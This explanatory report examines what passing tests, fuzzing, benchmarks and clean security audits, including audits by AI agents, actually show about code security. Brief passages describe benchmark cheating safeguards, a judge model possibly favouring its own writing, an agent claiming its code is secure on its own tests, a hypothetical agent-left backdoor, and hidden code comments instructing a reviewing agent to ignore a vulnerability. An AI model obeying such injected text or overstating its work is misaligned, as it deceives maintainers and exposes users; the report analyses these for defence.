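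Scores can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11.8 percent for secure code in the SusVibes paper but 7.8 percent in the table from Endor Labs. The two versions used different numbers of tasks, and Endor Labs added safeguards against cheating, but much of the gap could also be due to chance.

A security test written for one fix may also reject a different solution that is equally safe, so Zhao and colleagues checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that were too specific. Chen, Huang and colleagues checked their scanner, Semgrep, for false alarms. They inspected 120 of the programs it had flagged and judged about 11 percent vulnerable, 39 percent risky under certain conditions and 50 percent harmless.

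These false alarms have only a modest effect on the overall result. On average, 4.9 percent of solutions worked and didn't have the original flaw, but failed because the scanner flagged them. If all of those alarms were false, the average score for correct and secure code would rise from 11.6 to 16.5 percent. It is harder to measure how often insecure code is counted as secure, because a solution only has to pass tests with one known exploit and one scanner, and it may have flaws that neither can detect.

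A lenient standard can hide insecure code. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored 240 programs with a scanner that looks for seven dangerous patterns, such as running text from a user as a command. Each pattern found lowers a program's score by one seventh, and the passing score is 0.80, so a program with one dangerous pattern passes with 0.86. Taking security into account changed none of the three agents' scores, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the lenient threshold.

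Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to rate the tickets that agents wrote, with the name of each ticket's author hidden. Terra was also one of the eight models in the study, and its tickets received the highest share of good ratings, at 92.1 percent. They may have been the best, or Terra may have favored its own writing style in its ratings. Human ratings of the same tickets would help show which explanation is right.

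The same issue arises in a larger study of real projects, *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026), which examined 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests that coding agents had submitted. The study looked for "security smells", which a poster by Sakib and colleagues defines as patterns indicating risk. A smell isn't necessarily a vulnerability. For example, a password in a file is dangerous if it opens a real account but harmless if it is a dummy for testing. According to the poster, one of the study's questions is how many of the flagged secrets are genuine.

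Language models made the initial judgments, so somebody would have to check each verdict. According to Vaughan (2026), the researchers used two openly available models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. People also classified changes independently by hand, and a third author resolved disagreements.

This manual work matters because even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading total when real problems are rare. In an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of 16,000 changes (320) contain a smell and the judge finds 90 percent of them (288). If it also wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 15,680 changes, that adds about 470 false alarms. The judge would then report a smell in 4.7 percent of the changes, more than twice the true rate, and most of its flags would be wrong. The same problem affects any judge that checks thousands of mostly harmless changes.

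If people check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged changes, they can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the total. The correction is only as accurate as their judgments, and two reviewers who share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous can agree and still be wrong. The corrected total also doesn't show which flags are false, so a maintainer who wants to know whether a particular pull request is safe still has to examine it.

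## What passing tests shows

The agent that built the file-sharing service reported that all tests passed and that the code was secure. How much the test results support the security claim depends on what the tests looked for and how their inputs were chosen.

### Functional tests, security tests and fuzzing

A functional test checks that a program does something it should do. A test for the file-sharing service might upload a document, download it again and compare the two copies. If the test passes, the feature worked that time with that document. A pass gives almost no information about what a stranger could do, because the test doesn't simulate a stranger's actions.

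A security test checks that the program refuses something it should refuse. For example, it might log in from a second account, request the first user's document and check that the program returns an error. A pass is direct evidence that this attack fails from this account and by this route. A preview page that shows the same document without checking permissions would need a separate test.

People and agents usually write these tests one at a time, so the tests cover only situations that someone thought of. Fuzzing depends less on foresight, because a tool called a fuzzer generates the inputs. A black-box fuzzer generates inputs without tracking what the program does with them. A coverage-guided fuzzer (also called a greybox fuzzer) records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps those that reach new parts, and makes small changes to them to produce more inputs.

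A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise a failure, and most look for crashes and hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) used this standard to compare ten human-written Linux tools with new versions that agents had written, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Fuzzing exposed 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the agents'. That is good evidence that the agents' programs were harder to crash, but a program can be insecure without crashing.

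One of the ten tools, tnftp, fetches files from other computers. An agent that audited the new version noticed that the program could print a server's replies directly to the user's terminal, so a malicious server could hide terminal commands in its replies. This wouldn't make the program crash or hang, so a fuzzer that looks only for those failures would count the run as a pass. Similarly, a fuzzer that tried random file numbers on the file-sharing service could download other people's documents without reporting a problem, unless someone had specified who may see which file.

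### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n tests and none of them fails. Suppose also that each test is an independent random draw from the same pool of inputs, and that a fraction p of the pool makes the program fail. A single test then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so we can ask how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5 percent chance:

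1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests all pass, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After a million passes, the bound is about three failures per million. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a million passes in a row would be less than 5 percent.

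The bound doesn't mean the program is 95 percent likely to have no flaws. A program that fails on one input in a million would pass a million random tests about 37 percent of the time.

This is useful information about accidents if the tests resemble ordinary use. If the service receives 10,000 such requests a day, a rate of three per million would produce about one failure a month, which the firm may find acceptable.

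### Very high reliability

Some systems need much lower failure rates, and two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't demonstrate them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or 10,000 machines running in parallel about 34 years.

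Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't avoid the problem by having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote on each decision. A majority would almost never be wrong at the same moment if each version failed rarely and independently of the others. But separate teams can make similar mistakes, they argued, and showing precisely enough that the versions fail independently would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

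In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini consider what a tester should believe after a system runs without failing. If the tester starts with no useful information about the failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only about one half. Raising that chance to 99 percent would take 99,000 failure-free hours. A tester who already had strong reasons to trust the system could claim more confidence, but most of it would come from those reasons and not from the tests.

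Both papers are about failures that nobody is trying to cause. The firm doesn't need aircraft-level reliability against accidents, because a failure every few months might only mean a user has to repeat an upload. But even an extremely low failure rate gives the firm little protection against someone looking for an input that causes a failure.

### When an attacker chooses the input

Suppose the agent left a debugging shortcut in the service, so that any request containing one particular 32-bit number skips the check on who may see a file. There are 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible numbers. A million uniformly random tests have about a 0.023 percent chance of including that number, so they will almost certainly all pass.

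The rule of three still gives a correct answer here. When the tester draws inputs at random, the failure rate is one in 4.29 billion, far below the bound of three in a million. But an attacker who has read the number in the source code doesn't draw at random and needs only one request.

The table shows how quickly random testing becomes hopeless as the secret number gets longer, for a tester who runs 1,000 tests per second.

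| Length of the number | Chance of hitting it in a million random tests | Time for a 95% chance of hitting it | Requests needed by an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Almost 100% | About 3 minutes | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.023% | About 149 days | 1 |
| 64 bits | About 1 in 18 trillion | About 1.75 billion years | 1 |

Coverage-guided fuzzers can sometimes do much better. If the program checks the number one byte at a time and runs different code after each correct byte, the fuzzer can keep each correct byte and move on to the next. Each byte has 256 possible values, so guessing all four would take about a thousand tries on average, provided the fuzzer always changed the right byte. If the program compares all 32 bits at once, a nearly correct guess runs the same code as any other wrong guess, so the fuzzer can't detect partial progress.

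The computer scientist John Rushby argued that tests may reveal little about untested inputs, because software can handle one input correctly and fail on its neighbour. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly from one load to the next. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that newer statistical methods don't assume that software behaves this smoothly. He accepts that anyone can write a small program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, but argues that typical programs aren't like that.

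This reply is reasonable for predicting how a typical program will behave on inputs like those already tested. It is weaker for security, because attackers look for the unusual branches that testing rarely reaches, and a malicious programmer can add one deliberately.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not seen

A fuzzing run that finds no flaws can still help estimate how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist trapping insects in a rain forest. If many species in the traps turned up only once, the forest probably contains many more that the ecologist hasn't caught. In fuzzing, each test input corresponds to an insect, and its species is something the program does with that input, such as taking a particular path through the code.

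The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will produce a new behaviour. It divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 1,000 random requests to the file-sharing service produce 40 different behaviours, 6 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next random request produces a new behaviour is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent.

This works because the 1,000 requests are independent draws from the same pool, so any of them could equally well have come last. The last request would have produced a new behaviour only if that behaviour appeared nowhere else in the run, which is true of 6 of the 1,000 requests. The next request comes from the same pool, so its chance of producing a new behaviour should also be about 6 in 1,000.

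Böhme uses this estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next test exposes a vulnerability when none has done so yet. If the fuzzer recognises vulnerabilities and counts each as a separate behaviour, the first one it triggers will be a new behaviour. The chance that the next test triggers one therefore can't be greater than the chance that it shows a new behaviour.

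In one of Böhme's examples, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the estimate had fallen below one in a million. Böhme then expected the fuzzer to need about 15 minutes to find another path, and estimated that it had already found about 98 percent of the paths it could reach. He suggested this as a sensible time to stop. The fuzzer ran for a week, with 973 million inputs, and never crashed the program.

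Applying the rule of three to the first 12 hours gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about 5 in 100 million. The Good-Turing figure is much higher because it counts every new path, including harmless ones. It is more useful for deciding whether to keep fuzzing, since it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code.

Testers often make that decision without any such figure. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer is part of a security certification for medical devices. The scheme had no threshold for sufficient fuzzing or acceptable residual risk, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. With a threshold, certificates would be roughly comparable, although they would all depend on the assumptions behind the estimate.

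### Where the estimates break down

An estimate of residual risk covers only flaws that the fuzzer can recognise and trigger. Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a vulnerability that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger the vulnerability, however long it runs, so its estimate will leave the vulnerability out.

The estimate also assumes a limited attacker. Böhme describes it as the chance that someone with similar or fewer resources than the tester, and a fuzzer that is no more efficient, finds a flaw the tester missed. But an attacker can read the code, which is how someone found the flaw in Suricata. An attacker can also target the least-tested parts of a program and learn from each failed attempt what to try next.

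The Good-Turing estimate and the rule of three both require tests to be independent draws from a pool that stays the same, and even the tester's own fuzzer can violate this requirement. A black-box fuzzer meets it because it ignores the program's responses, but a coverage-guided fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs, so its chance of finding a particular flaw can rise during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially understate the risk when applied to coverage-guided fuzzing. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk was acceptable might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

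Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the other direction. They consider fuzzers that record each block of code as a separate behaviour, so one test can show many behaviours. If the first test runs 23 blocks, 23 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in one test, so the Good-Turing estimate is 23, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one behaviour that has appeared only once, and divide by the total number of tests. This gives 1 for the first test and cannot exceed 1. On eight real programs, the typical error of their improved estimator was about one fifth of Good-Turing's.

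The two findings are compatible, because one error comes from fuzzers that learn and the other from counting related pieces of code as separate discoveries. Both can affect the same run, and a tester may not know which is larger. For a firm deciding whether to release a service, an estimate that is too low is worse because it can lead the firm to stop searching too early, while one that is too high mainly wastes computing time.

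### The cost of finding more flaws

A firm that isn't satisfied with a clean run could pay for more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much this would help, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and two popular coverage-guided fuzzers. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again. But finding new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines, because the number must be multiplied by some factor for each additional flaw.

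A fuzzer finds the easy flaws early, and the ones that remain are harder to hit. Suppose one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in two million triggers the second, one in four million triggers the third, and so on. A fleet of machines that finds the first flaw in a day must double in size to find the second within a day, and double again to find the third.

Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical case in which Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then runs them on 2.5 million machines for another month and finds five critical flaws. After Google fixes those, an attacker running the same fuzzers on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

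This is partly reassuring, because an attacker who uses the same method with somewhat more computing power gains little over the defender. It also means the defender can't expect to eliminate the remaining flaws by buying more machines. But the prediction is uncertain at such large scales. Böhme and Falk simulated larger fleets by taking recordings of real fuzzing runs and dividing the times by the number of machines. Their measurements of vulnerabilities covered at most a 256-fold increase in machines, whereas the hypothetical attacker has 10,000 times as many as Google had at first. They also assumed that machines can share discoveries instantly, so real costs would be higher.

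The exponential cost applies to one fuzzer with a fixed way of generating inputs. A better fuzzer, or a person who reads the code, may find the next flaw cheaply. Shafique and colleagues fuzzed their programs with random inputs, an older method, and with AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer. AFL++ found more failures overall, but random inputs found some that AFL++ missed. Once a fuzzer stops finding flaws, switching to another method may therefore be a better use of money than adding machines.

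### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

Agents often write both a program and its tests. If an agent misunderstands what the program should do, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes any logged-in user may download any file will write code that checks only for a login. It may then test that a visitor without a login gets an error and that a logged-in user gets the file. Both tests will pass. Tests used to judge a patch can have the same problem if the patch's author writes them.

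Suppose an agent misunderstands an important requirement in 10 of 100 programs. If it writes the tests from the same misunderstanding, all 10 faulty programs pass. Now suppose a separate tester writes the tests, and misunderstands the requirement one time in ten, independently of the agent. If the tester catches the error the rest of the time, about one faulty program passes. Real testers are rarely fully independent, so the true number is probably between one and ten.

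Shafique and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having one agent turn a tool's manual into a checklist of features and write tests for each item before other agents wrote any code. The code therefore couldn't influence these first tests, though both relied on the same checklist. The researchers also included publicly available tests where these existed. Separate agents, which hadn't seen the coding agent's work in progress, audited the finished program.

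The agents' version of less, a program for reading text files, still had serious gaps after four rounds of audits and a set of tests in which 1,217 of 1,221 passed. Eleven options had no effect because the program accepted and stored each setting but never used it. Some of the tests only checked that the program accepted an option.

The agents' version of make, a tool that builds software from source code, passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 audit rounds, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. When Shafique and colleagues then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, including the database PostgreSQL, they found many missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

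These packages were a better test because their developers had written them for their own purposes, without seeing the agents' checklist. The packages used combinations of features that the agents hadn't tried. Tests against independently written software have also caught errors in code that came with a mathematical proof. But no single outside source is sufficient. The agents' version of grep, a tool for searching text, lacked one documented option. Neither the agents' tests nor the original project's tests revealed this, but a later audit round did.

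Separately written programs can also fail in the same way. The human and agent versions of grep both hung on certain search patterns because they used the same library to process them. A tester who judged the agent version by whether it behaved like the human one would have mistaken the hang for correct behaviour. In total, three of the five failures in the agents' programs came from existing libraries.

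Like the broken options in `less`, a security setting can have no effect. For example, the file-sharing service might let an owner mark a link as private and store the setting, but never apply it. A test that only checks whether the service saves the setting would pass. A tester who starts from the threat model and hasn't read the agent's tests is more likely to open the private link from a second account and see whether the document appears.

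## What an audit that finds nothing shows

The file-sharing firm may not want to rely on tests that the agent wrote for its own code. It can ask for an audit, in which someone else examines the service and reports any vulnerabilities. If the auditors report none, the value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if there was one.

### What an audit covers

An audit has a scope (the parts of the code and the kinds of attack that the auditors consider), a number of hours, a method and a version of the code. A report on the service might read:

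> Two auditors each spent 80 hours reading revision 212 and sending requests to a test copy. They looked for ways one user could reach another user's files. They did not examine the library that unpacks uploads or the hosting company. They found no vulnerabilities.

A favourable summary of an audit can leave out a lot. In 2016 the company Cure53 audited curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2016), curl's lead developer, explains in *curl security audit* that he asked for the audit because he felt the project might be missing something, although it already ran thousands of tests and frequent automated scans. Cure53 called its overall impression of curl's security "positive", but its report listed 23 findings from about twenty days of work, including nine vulnerabilities.

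In a penetration test, the testers attack a running system, often without seeing its source code. They may discover a badly configured server that someone reading the code would never see, but the test can be narrower than a full audit because they can stop once they have found one way in. A compliance certificate states that an organisation met a list of requirements, such as keeping access logs and training its staff. If a yearly penetration test is one of those requirements, the certificate shows that the test took place, but the firm would have to read the test report to learn what the test covered.

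### What a clean report is worth

Suppose half of all services like the firm's contain a serious flaw of the kind the auditors look for, and the auditors catch it 60 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 services, 500 have the flaw. The auditors catch it in 300 and miss it in 200. The other 500 services also get clean reports, assuming the auditors raise no false alarms, so 200 of the 700 clean reports are wrong.

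| Chance that the auditors catch the flaw | Clean reports per 1,000 audits | Clean reports on flawed services | Share of clean reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 400 | 44% |
| 60% | 700 | 200 | 29% |
| 90% | 550 | 50 | 9% |
| 99% | 505 | 5 | 1% |

A clean report from weak auditors barely changes the original 50 percent. A clean report is also more likely to be wrong when more services have flaws to begin with. On the difficult features in the SusVibes benchmark, about four in five of the best agent's working solutions were insecure. If 80 percent of services had a flaw, auditors with a 60 percent catch rate would give clean reports to 520 out of 1,000 services, and 62 percent of those 520 would have a flaw.

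An audit catches none of the flaws in code that the auditors never saw. Euler Finance, for example, ran a lending service as a set of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Several firms had audited the contracts. In 2022 Euler's developers added a function that let users donate part of their deposits to the service's reserves, but it didn't check whether a donor's remaining deposits still covered the donor's loans. In March 2023 an attacker used the function to deliberately make one account insolvent, then used a second account to collect the discount that Euler offered to anyone who took over a bad loan. The attacker took about $197 million, though Euler later recovered most of it.

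The audits from before the change could not have covered the new function. But a reviewer for Sherlock, a company that both audits and insures smart contracts, had examined the change and missed the flaw. Sherlock acknowledged the miss and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim. By checking the scope and version of each audit, users could have learned that the older ones didn't cover the new function, but not that Sherlock's review had missed the flaw.

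### How often auditors miss flaws

Researchers can estimate what share of flaws auditors catch by giving them a program whose flaws the researchers already know. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review one small web application. None found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

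The developers were freelancers working alone, and a specialist team with several weeks might do much better. The study also covered only one application, so it can't show how catch rates vary between kinds of software. It does give good reason not to treat one person's review as thorough.

What an audit finds depends as much on the method as on the person doing it. In *One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams looked for vulnerabilities in two electronic health record systems using four methods: planned manual attacks, exploratory manual attacks, an automated attack tool, and static analysis, in which a program searches the source code for suspicious patterns. Hardly any flaws were found by more than one method. Static analysis found the most coding errors, while planned manual attacks found the most design flaws. The missing permission check in the file-sharing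 service is a design flaw of this sort, because the code that serves the file looks normal.

AI tools also differ in what they find. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* compares three scanners on a 50,000-line Java application. Two used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one gave it simple instructions and the other divided the work among agents that each looked for one class of vulnerability. The third was Claude Security, a commercial scanner from Anthropic based on Claude Opus 4.7. Of the 59 distinct findings, only 3 (5 percent) were reported by all three scanners. A single scanner accounted for 42.

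This doesn't mean that each scanner misses 95 percent of the flaws, because many of the findings were false alarms, and scanners have no reason to agree on those. The multi-agent scanner and Claude Security each found the two clearest real flaws, while the simple scanner found neither. One flaw let users bypass an authorisation check. The other let them open records that weren't theirs by changing an identifier, as with the numbered links in the file-sharing service.

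Contrast Security sells a competing approach that watches applications while they run, and its published counts are inconsistent. The scanners returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, 63 in total, but its overlap figures imply 79. The 5 percent is therefore a rough indication at best. But repeated scans also disagreed with each other. When the company ran the simple scanner three times on the same code, only 6 of about 35 distinct findings appeared every time, and nearly half appeared once. With Opus, 7 of about 28 appeared every time. If one of these scanners reports nothing, running it again might produce a finding.

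### Anderson's million flaws

Even an auditor with enormous resources may miss the flaw that an attacker finds. The computer scientist Ross Anderson showed this with an invented example in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In his example, a very large program has a million flaws, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average.

1. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours. The chance of finding a particular flaw is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. With a million flaws to find, the attacker can expect to find about one.
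2. A defender tests for ten million hours. The chance of finding a particular flaw is ten million in a billion, or about 1 percent, so the defender can expect to find about 10,000 flaws.
3. The attacker's flaw is one of the million, so the chance that the defender has already found it is also about 1 percent.

The defender has worked 10,000 times as long as the attacker and found 10,000 times as many flaws, but has probably still missed the one the attacker found. The defender would need about 693 million hours to have an even chance of finding that flaw first. Although the program has a million flaws, a 160-hour audit would find 0.16 of them on average, and about 85 percent of such audits would find none.

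The result depends on every flaw being equally rare. Suppose instead that the program has 1,000 flaws, each taking a million hours to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours can still expect to find about one. But the defender's ten million hours are enough to find each flaw ten times over, so the chance of having missed the attacker's flaw is only about 1 in 22,000.

Real programs probably contain both easy and hard-to-find flaws. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing data suggest that flaws become steadily harder to find as testers remove the easy ones, which brings a well-tested program closer to Anderson's example. Attackers and defenders don't search at random either. An attacker who looks in the same obvious places as the defender will mostly find flaws that the defender has already fixed.

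### Estimating the flaws that two audits missed

If a firm pays for two separate audits, it can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first auditor finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second auditor found 10 of the first one's 20 flaws, or half. If the second auditor finds about half of all flaws, then 15 is half of the total, which must be about 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

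N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together, the auditors found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If they had found 14 flaws in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 300/14, or about 21. They would have found 21 different flaws, so the firm could expect almost none to remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of 8 would give about 38 flaws and an overlap of 12 would give 25, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The method also assumes that both auditors examined the same version, that all their findings are real, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. False alarms that only one auditor reports inflate the estimate.

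The formula doesn't work when both reports are clean, because it then divides zero by zero. The firm could instead ask a third person to plant ten flaws in a copy of the code before the audit. If the auditors find nine of the planted flaws and nothing else, the clean result for the rest of the code is much more convincing, but only for flaws like the planted ones.

### Two copies of one model

The most important assumption in capture-recapture is that a flaw the first auditor misses is no harder than average for the second to find. This assumption fails badly if both auditors are copies of one model. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and the model can recognise only 20 of them. Each copy finds 18 of those 20, with 16 in common. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 16, or about 20. The copies have found 20 different flaws between them, so the firm concludes that none are left. But the code still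 has the 20 flaws that the model can't recognise, and more copies of it wouldn't find them.

An audit can miss the same problems every time it is run, so consistent results can give false reassurance. Snyk (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with 44 reference findings from its own static analysis tool. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 High gave perfectly stable results across its five runs, but every run missed all the reference findings about path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach other files.

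Copies can also agree on something false. In another of the applications, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and never ran it. All 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw in the largest application, where the static analysis tool had probably missed a real one. Because the runs were unanimous both times, the vote didn't help distinguish the real flaw from the false one.

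Snyk sells the tool that supplied the reference findings, so the results can't establish which method is more accurate. The repeated misses are still useful evidence because they don't depend on the outcome of that comparison. They are also compatible with the low repeatability that Contrast Security found, though the two results seem to conflict. In Snyk's data, when a configuration matched a reference finding at all, it usually did so in all five runs, whereas half of its other findings appeared in only one. Repeating a scan therefore helps find flaws that the model detects some of the time, but not those it never detects.

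People share blind spots too, particularly if they trained together or use the same checklist. A firm can reduce the problem by hiring auditors with different methods. But if the auditors divide the code between them, they will have few findings in common because they looked in different places, and the estimate will be too high.

### Agents that audit agents' code

Agents make it easy to audit the same program many times. When Shafique and colleagues had agents rewrite ten Linux tools, they required two kinds of audit before fuzzing the results. In the first, a fresh agent compared the program with its documentation. Once that agent accepted the program, another looked for security flaws with standard debugging and analysis tools and rated each finding high, medium or low. A coding agent then repaired the flaws, and both audits ran again. This continued until a security audit reported nothing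 rated high or medium, or until 20 audits had run.

The smallest tools needed one or two security audits, while `make` needed fourteen. In `dash`, a program that runs typed commands, one auditing agent noticed that an error could make the program skip the code that resets its state. The auditor built an input that caused an endless loop, and the coding agent fixed the fault.

Later audits kept finding problems that earlier ones had missed. In `less`, one round found a place where the program failed to close a file, the next found three more, and the last turned up two rounds later. Agents also reported faults that didn't exist. One auditor of `grep` misread the manual and had correct behaviour changed, but the next auditor noticed and reversed the change.

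A single clean audit is a weak reason to stop checking. Suppose one serious flaw remains and each audit has a 30 percent chance of finding it. The next audit will be clean 70 percent of the time, the next three will all be clean 34 percent of the time, and the next five 17 percent. A firm could require several clean audits before it accepts the code, but these figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If the model doing the audits can't recognise the flaw, every audit will be clean.

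The researchers had forbidden the auditors to fuzz the programs, so the later fuzzing was a partial check on the auditors' work. Apart from the failures in existing libraries, it found only two programs that took far too long on unusual inputs, and no memory errors in code that the agents had written. The audits may partly explain this result, but the study had no unaudited programs for comparison.

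*The End of Code Review* argues that agents should take over routine review from people because human review is also weak. It cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers rarely caught deep errors and mostly commented on style and small improvements. It adds that developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their time on reviews. Under its proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, including security-critical code in regulated systems.

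The paper also considers several objections. An agent may approve a change when a person would have admitted to being unsure, so the paper proposes requiring several agents to agree. A reviewer from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code may overlook the very flaws that agent tends to produce, so the paper proposes using a reviewer that specialises in security. An attacker could also hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling the reviewing agent to ignore a vulnerability. Human reviewers don't have this problem, and the paper accepts that nobody has fully solved it.

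The paper's criticism of human review is stronger than its case for replacing it with agent review. Agreement among agents only helps if they fail independently, and Snyk's results show that the failures of copies of one model can be far from independent. The paper also describes agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same code always gets the same review, but neither vendor's measurements support this.

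### The Mythos scan of curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was so good at finding vulnerabilities that only selected organisations would get access at first. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access scanned curl with the model and sent him the report. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), the scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were limitations curl's documentation already described.

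People disagreed about what this meant. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had mainly been marketing, since he saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools. He allowed that other projects might see different results. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* describes another view, that the short list reflected the quality of curl's code. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and to more than a dozen published vulnerabilities, so Mythos was searching code whose easier flaws had already been fixed.

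Mozilla had reported that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Stenberg told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se, in *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, that he didn't know enough to explain the contrast. Firefox is much larger than curl, and Mozilla may have run many more scans.

The number of findings alone can't show how secure the code is, because it depends on both how many flaws the code has and what share of them the scanner catches. A scanner that catches every vulnerability would find one in a program that has one, but so would a scanner that catches 2 percent, on average, in a program that has 50.

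Later discoveries have made the first of these explanations much less plausible for curl. In October 2026 the project fixed a flaw in how curl uploads files over HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* (2026) reports that a malicious server could corrupt the memory of a computer uploading to it, and that the flaw's discoverer had run code on such a computer. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the victim's version of curl, and most real attempts would probably only crash the program. The flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. The scan took place before 8.21.0 was released, so the flaw was almost certainly in the code that Mythos examined.

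*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the vulnerability Mythos found was one of 22 fixed in the same release. Before the scan, curl had received 188 CVE numbers in its whole history, according to Security.NL's *AI-model Mythos ontdekt low severity kwetsbaarheid in Curl*. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, some of them before the scan. That month a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 more, and the team accepted five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

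These figures show that a short list of findings is weak evidence of how many bugs remain, even in heavily tested code. Stenberg made the same point in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), where he credited curl's good result to decades of steady work and warned that it didn't mean the code had no bugs. The figures don't show that Mythos was worse than other tools, since it produced one report in May, while many people with many tools searched curl over the following months.

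### What audits cost

An automated scan can be very cheap. Contrast Security paid $315 for a simple scan of 1.8 million lines of code, which took seven hours. On the 50,000-line application, the simple scanner cost $3, the multi-agent scanner cost $50, and Claude Security cost $236 and took 45 minutes. The company estimated that running the multi-agent scanner on all 1.8 million lines would have cost between $43,000 and $107,000. None of these prices includes checking the findings, which can cost far more than the scan.

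Human audits usually take days or weeks. For smart contracts, firms commonly charge from several thousand dollars for a simple contract to more than 100,000 dollars for a complicated one, and some projects hold contests with prizes instead. For other software, the cost of labour gives a rough lower bound. Contrast Security estimates that a security engineer's time costs 72 dollars an hour, so the 160 hours the two auditors spent on the file-sharing service would cost 11,520 dollars. An outside firm would charge more. If the service had 50,000 lines, they would have covered about 310 lines an hour. At the same pace, 1.8 million lines would take about 5,800 hours and cost around 415,000 dollars.

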